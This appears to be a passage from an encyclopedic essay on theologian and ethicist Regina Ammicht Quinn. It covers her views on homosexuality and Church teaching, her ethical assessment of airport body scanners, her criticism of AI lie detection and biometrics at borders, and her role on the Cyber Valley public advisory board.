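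She grants at the outset that a shared identity can help people fight for their rights, but she leaves this difficulty unresolved. Gay people who face discrimination need a name for what they have in common, and a movement that gave up the category too early would lose a useful tool. Her co-editor Reck spoke more concretely at a debate in Milan about the issue they edited. According to Gionata, in *"Avvenire" tells the Milan conference on Concilium and "homosexuality"*, he recalled that American psychiatrists had stopped classing homosexuality as an illness only in 1973, and the World Health Organization only in 1992.

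### The disagreement with Rome

Ammicht Quinn and the Church disagree about sexual acts, but they are closer than her introduction might suggest on whether to define people by a single identity. In a 1986 letter, the Vatican's doctrinal office also declined to define people by their sexual orientation, because it held that every person is first of all a creature and child of God.

Pope Benedict XVI gave the official reason in a 2010 interview book, which Goertz (2023) quotes. He said that sexuality is by nature meant to bring man and woman together and so give humanity children and a future, and that anything else goes against its nature. He added that the Church must hold to this even if it is unpopular in the present age. The bishops' synods on the family in 2014 and 2015 did not change the teaching. According to *Homosexuality and Christian Ethics*, the Church became more open towards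 homosexual people but still judged homosexual acts immoral. In December 2023 the Vatican allowed priests to bless same-sex couples informally, again without changing the doctrine.

Ammicht Quinn points out that heterosexuals also have sex without wanting children, but the Church is consistent here because it rejects contraception too. Infertile couples are a harder case. The Church marries them, and its theologians explain that their intercourse is still of the kind that leads to children. This explanation assumes that the moral meaning of sex lies in the type of act. For Ammicht Quinn, it lies in how two people treat each other and what their love does for those around them. By that measure, a same-sex couple can meet all three marks she took from the Church.

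She has pursued the same questions in the dispute over "gender", the term for what societies make of the difference between the sexes. Many Catholic critics attack it as an ideology. In a 2017 essay, she calls it a category of analysis that her grandmother might have liked. With Gero Bauer and Ingrid Hotz-Davies, she also edited *Die Naturalisierung des Geschlechts* (The naturalisation of gender, 2018), on why the division into exactly two sexes is so persistent.

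### The Festschrift of 2017

In the year Ammicht Quinn turned sixty, colleagues honoured her with a Festschrift, a collection of essays for a scholar's anniversary. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists it among the books edited by Cordula Brand of the University of Tübingen. Both halves of its title, *Ethik in den Kulturen – Kulturen in der Ethik* (Ethics in cultures – cultures in ethics), fit the way Ammicht Quinn works.

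She looks for ethics in culture, including popular culture. Besides the essay on *Kids*, she has written about the film *Run Lola Run*, fashion, Barbie and He-Man, and novels by J. M. Coetzee and José Saramago. She also looks at how culture influences ethics. For example, she points out that Western moralists treat their own recent idea of homosexuality as if it were timeless. In 2002 she wrote the entry on *Kulturethik*, the ethics of culture, for a German handbook of ethics.

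## The ethics of security technology and AI

Ammicht Quinn's first reports on security technology were about a machine that shows the body under clothes. Engineers in the TeraSec project were building a detector for explosives, germs and chemicals hidden in letters, luggage or on a person up to about twenty metres away. In February 2007, Ammicht Quinn and Pabst's *Ethical Advisory Service for TeraSec* examined what the detector would mean for security, freedom, justice and privacy.

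They placed all surveillance somewhere between control and care. Hospital staff watch patients because they care for them, and guards watch prisoners because they mistrust them, but from the outside the two can look the same. Surveillance meant to prevent crimes can extend this mistrust to everybody, treating them as "guilty until found innocent". Guards watching an entrance hall can't look at everyone equally closely. The two ethicists expected them to pick out people who were young and male, black, Arab, visibly Muslim or visibly poor, and doubted that rules and good intentions would prevent this.

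### Ethicists alongside the engineers

A larger project, THEBEN, ran from October 2007 to the end of 2010. Its name is a German abbreviation for the ethical monitoring and evaluation of terahertz detection systems and the search for norms to govern them. Ammicht Quinn directed it, according to *THEBEN*, IZEW's own description of the project. Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded it through a civil security research programme and also funded the five scanner projects that her team accompanied.

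The ethicists worked with the engineers while the scanners were still in development. Michael Nagenborg, a member of the team, called this "ethics as a partner in technology design". It meant that they could ask for changes, such as a different picture on the operator's screen, when they could have done little more than approve or reject a finished product. In July 2010 the team held a workshop on how scanners affect travellers with disabilities. The project received additional funding for this subject that year because it had become so important.

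None of the five engineering projects had the ethicists on its staff. In the final report, *Terahertz-Detektionssysteme* (Terahertz detection systems), Ammicht Quinn, Rampp and colleagues (2011) recommended the same arrangement for future research because it had allowed them to compare the technologies.

### What a body scanner shows

Terahertz waves lie between microwaves and infrared light. They pass through clothing but not through water, metal or ceramics. Skin contains a lot of water, so the waves stop there, and a scanner produces an image of the skin and anything on it. A passive scanner measures only the radiation that already comes from the person. An active scanner also illuminates the person, which creates shadows and makes the image look more three-dimensional and more naked.

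In October 2008, when the European Commission wanted to allow scanners that examine passengers' bodies at airports, Germans called them *Nacktscanner* ("naked scanners") and mostly opposed them. After a failed attempt to bomb an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, the debate turned to what the scanners might prevent, and the more neutral "body scanner" caught on. In June 2010 the Commission switched to "security scanner". Ammicht Quinn and colleagues point out that the devices had not changed, and they kept "body scanner" because it at least names what the machine examines.

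By then engineers seemed to have solved the problem of naked images with software that showed a stick figure instead and marked the places where it had found something. This helps most passengers, but the software of the time could detect an object without being able to identify it. It would mark a breast prosthesis, an insulin port, a urine bag, an incontinence pad or an artificial bowel outlet just as it would a ceramic knife. The older metal detectors had ignored most of these. For people who have such medical aids, the stick figure makes the loss of privacy worse, because it shows the guard exactly where to look.

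The scanner therefore depends on an assumption about what a normal body is like. The University of Tübingen's *KRETA Flyer* describes this as a norm that society has produced. Transgender people, menstruating women and people with piercings may deviate from it, which could make them suspects at the airport. Ammicht Quinn had already written about the harm done by ideals of the perfect body.

Other passengers have trouble with the procedure itself. Some can't raise their arms or hold still, small children may not want to go in alone, and the portals didn't seem suitable for wheelchairs. But some disabled travellers benefit from the change, because their metal implants no longer set off the alarm.

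The team went through the design choices and asked which objections each could meet:

| Objection | Design change | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Guards see passengers naked | Software produces a stick figure before anyone sees the scan | The marks still reveal prostheses, pads and piercings |
| Someone may misuse the images | The scanner stores nothing | Nobody can go back to find out why it missed a weapon |
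| The radiation may be harmful | Passive scanners emit none | Active scanners need long-term studies |
| Passengers can't see who examines their image | The guard at the portal reads the stick figure | Bystanders may see the screen, as they did in the first German trials in Hamburg |
| People may not know about the scan | Operators install scanners visibly and explain them | Visible scanners are easier for attackers to prepare for |
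| Some people can't or won't use the scanner | Guards offer a conventional check | Some people find a pat-down more intrusive |

Most of the problems that the engineers can't solve must be handled through the conventional check. Ammicht Quinn and colleagues write that choosing it must not arouse suspicion or require a justification, but elsewhere in the report they describe it as an option for people who refuse the scanner "with good reasons". The first version is clearly better, because a passenger with a urine bag who has to explain why she is avoiding the scanner will have to mention the bag she wanted to keep private.

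The team wanted continuous checks on whether scanners improve security or only move the danger elsewhere. They admitted that the ban on storing images would make these checks harder, but thought privacy mattered more. This seems reasonable, since an airport can also test its scanners by sending staff through with dummy weapons.

A more serious limitation is that the team didn't examine how well the scanners worked. They took the developers' aims as given and left effectiveness to other experts. Their conclusion that scanners can be acceptable at airports therefore depends on a benefit they hadn't measured, as they acknowledged.

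The team was stricter about scanners outside airports. Airports already have detailed rules about who may carry what, but a scanner at a railway station would mostly find things passengers are allowed to have. The team would accept scanners in schools, public offices and local transport only during a specific threat, and in stadiums only with much better software. It ruled out scanners in ordinary public squares. This was a practical issue, because one manufacturer was already advertising its terahertz cameras for "urban surveillance".

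In November 2011 the EU adopted rules for airport scanners that banned stored images, excluded X-ray devices and gave passengers the right to choose another check. The rules match several of the team's recommendations, but Germany's data protection commissioner and many others had made similar demands, so it is hard to say how much the team contributed. Ammicht Quinn later led a follow-up project for the same ministry. According to IZEW's *KRETA*, it focused mainly on people with special physical conditions and on which people security technologies include or exclude.

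### Security as one value among others

The general theory behind this work is in *Sicherheitsethik* (Security ethics), a volume Ammicht Quinn edited in 2014, with contributions from her research group. In her introduction, she cites the usual definition of security as a "state of being unthreatened", which can be objective or only felt. She finds that this definition leaves the important questions open, such as which kinds of security are desirable, how people should produce them and how much is enough.

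Ammicht Quinn examines the constellations in which the concept of security appears instead of giving it a tighter definition. In a lecture a few years later, she credited this approach to Theodor W. Adorno and quoted his remark that people define concepts in pursuit of an "idol of security" (Ammicht Quinn, 2017). In the introduction, she traces the concept's history. Latin *securitas* comes from *sine cura*, "without worry", and for Cicero it meant peace of mind. In the following century, it appeared on a coin of the emperor Caligula as a public good that Romans owed to their ruler. For a long time Europeans regarded security as a gift from God or fate, and only later as something they had to produce.

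This history helps explain what she calls the security paradox. People in rich countries live in the safest societies that have ever existed, but they keep demanding more security. She illustrates the attraction of safety with Lion Feuchtwanger's version of a story from the *Odyssey*. The enchantress Circe has turned Odysseus's sailors into pigs, and when he comes to rescue them, they refuse to become human again because they are safer in the sty than at sea.

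People commonly think of security either as the condition for having any other values or as one value that competes with freedom, justice and privacy. Ammicht Quinn objects that the first view makes security absolute and removes it from ethical debate. She prefers the second because it lets people ask what they are giving up for security and whether they are becoming more secure in return.

The scanner report argues against dismissing privacy on the grounds that "everything beats being dead". If that settles the matter, it warns, life overrides every other value, and politicians can justify almost any measure by pointing to a danger that may never materialise. But it also grants that without a basic level of security nobody can make plans and there can be no justice. These views are compatible if basic security is a condition for other values and any security beyond it competes with them.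 Airport scanners go beyond the basic level, since flying was already the safest way to travel.

Even the image of balancing freedom against security can mislead, because freedom consists of definite rights that belong to individuals, whereas security can become an aim of the state without any clear limit. One passenger's rights then look small beside security before anyone has compared the two. The idea of a "lesser evil" has a similar weakness, because the worse the feared evil is, the more harm the idea seems to permit.

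For any security measure, Ammicht Quinn would first ask who defined the problem, and in what words. She would also ask who benefits, whom the measure restricts or harms, and who is responsible when its effects occur far from the decision. Finally, she would compare how large the risk is with how large it feels. She thinks people tend to fear hijackers too much and road traffic too little.

She later applied this approach to cities and policing. Her expert report for a national congress on crime prevention, *Prävention und Freiheit* (Prevention and freedom; Ammicht Quinn, 2016), covered video surveillance, football violence and crime prevention after the rise in the number of asylum seekers in 2015. *Leitlinien für eine gerechte Verteilung von Sicherheit in der Stadt* (Ammicht Quinn, 2017) offered guidelines for distributing security fairly within a city.

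### AI at the border

In July 2022 Ammicht Quinn discussed AI and migration in a Cyber Valley interview titled *Der Grenzschutz darf nicht über Menschenrechten stehen* (Border protection must not take precedence over human rights). Her main example was iBorderCTRL, an EU research project on automated lie detection. A traveller answers questions from a friendly or stern animated border guard on a screen while software checks for signs of deception. Ammicht Quinn said that refugees with traumatic experiences would react to the guard with more nervousness or mistrust than other people, and that the system classified these reactions as lying and recommended sending the refugees back.

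She somewhat overstated the evidence when she described the detectors as in use at the Greek border. iBorderCTRL was a trial that had ended in 2019, and its developers had designed it for ordinary travellers from outside the EU. But her objection doesn't depend on these details. Asylum seekers have more reason than most people to be frightened, and a system that treats nervousness as a sign of deceit will make the most mistakes with frightened people.

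Ammicht Quinn concluded that no technology should be allowed to make decisions about people's lives. She also opposed partial automation, because officials tend to attribute too much objectivity to a machine's result. When the interviewer suggested that machines might be fairer than border guards, she agreed that people are not neutral but thought it too simple to set people against machines when the two act together.

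The ban on partial automation is hard to apply. Germany's migration office, for example, uses dialect-recognition software to check where asylum seekers come from. An official still makes the decision, but may give the result a lot of weight. Ammicht Quinn called the practice nonsense, because the software makes many errors and languages don't stop at national borders. If the software were accurate, though, it would be much less clear whether it partly automated the decision or only provided evidence.

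Her warning about biometric databases is stronger because it applies even to systems that work perfectly. Whoever builds such a database can't know who will control it later. Police training projects in Afghanistan, for example, had stored participants' names, photographs, fingerprints and scans. After the Taliban took power, people feared that the Taliban had these records and that visiting a government office could be fatal.

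Ammicht Quinn wants AI used at borders for translation, for legal and bureaucratic questions, and for rescuing people at sea. But much of the equipment used for rescue is also used to keep people out, which is the problem of control and care from the 2007 report. A drone that finds a boat can bring help or a patrol that turns it back, and which one it brings is a political decision. She also pointed out that refugees take more dangerous routes when drones, thermal cameras and heartbeat sensors cover the easier ones.

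Another use of AI is the digital afterlife, the subject of her recent essay "Tod und Technologie". A company can train AI on the messages and recordings of someone who has died, so that relatives can talk to an imitation. Her questions about security measures would be useful here too. A company that sells such imitations has an interest in defining grief as a lack of contact, because it can supply contact. The company profits, while the dead person may never have agreed to be imitated, and it is unclear who would be responsible if the imitation said something cruel.

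### The Cyber Valley board and the charge of lending legitimacy

Cyber Valley brings public research institutions together with companies, including Amazon. In late 2018, students occupied a lecture hall at the University of Tübingen to protest against the network. They objected to the companies' influence on public research and feared that the results would be useful for surveillance and weapons. In March 2026, Cyber Valley marked its tenth anniversary with an article titled "The lecture hall occupation and its consequences—in dialog with society". The title describes the protest in friendly terms, but the protesters wanted the companies out, and many had not been asking for a dialogue.

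Ammicht Quinn had already considered the question of weapons in *Sicherheitsethik*, where she and Nagenborg wrote about how hard it is to separate civil from military technology. They connected this with the "civil clauses" by which some German universities commit themselves to peaceful research, and urged participants in that debate not to neglect borderline cases. Much of machine learning is a borderline case, since a method for tracking objects in a video can be used on both footballers and military targets.

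The Public Advisory Board began work in 2019. According to Cyber Valley, at the meeting where Ammicht Quinn became its spokesperson, the board also recommended that scientists consider possible applications and their effects on society early in their research. In 2020 it published a mission statement on its core task and the contexts and consequences of its work, according to a news item in Cyber Valley's *Regina Ammicht Quinn*. As its name implies, the board gives advice, so its influence depends on whether researchers and the network follow that advice.

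In the 2022 interview, Ammicht Quinn explained that the board asks young researchers where their work might lead in the best and worst cases, and what they can do now to influence this. Some reply that they only do research and that the question has nothing to do with them, while others are well aware of the problem. Choosing when to ask is difficult, particularly in basic research. At the start of a project, researchers can still change a lot but can hardly imagine the product. By the time they know what it will look like, it is often too late to change it.

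A critic of Cyber Valley could object that such a board mainly helps the network, because companies and the university can point to an independent ethicist whenever someone protests, while the research continues much as before. The same objection applies to the scanner project, where one ministry paid both the engineers and the ethicists, and the ethicists recommended more research of the kind they were doing.

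Ammicht Quinn and her colleagues wrote in 2011 that ethics is not a tool for winning acceptance, and that advertising professionals are far better at that. Ethicists ask about *acceptability*, meaning whether people have good reasons to accept something. Frightened people may accept a measure without good reasons. In the preface to *Sicherheitsethik*, she adds that ethics is part of the research process itself and doesn't legitimise technologies that others have already developed or decisions they have already taken.

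This describes her intention, but critics worry about the effect. A sincere ethicist can still make a project look more respectable than it is. Working inside the process can make this problem worse, because people who have helped to improve a device may find it harder to say that nobody should build it.

Her record on the scanners is a better defence. The team showed that the solution engineers preferred harmed some of the most vulnerable passengers, criticised the Commission's wording and rejected several uses that would have brought manufacturers more business. Researchers who only wanted to please their funder would be unlikely to have done this. The Cyber Valley board is harder to judge in the same way, because it could ask good questions and still change very little. The best evidence of its influence would be a list of projects that researchers altered or abandoned because of its advice.
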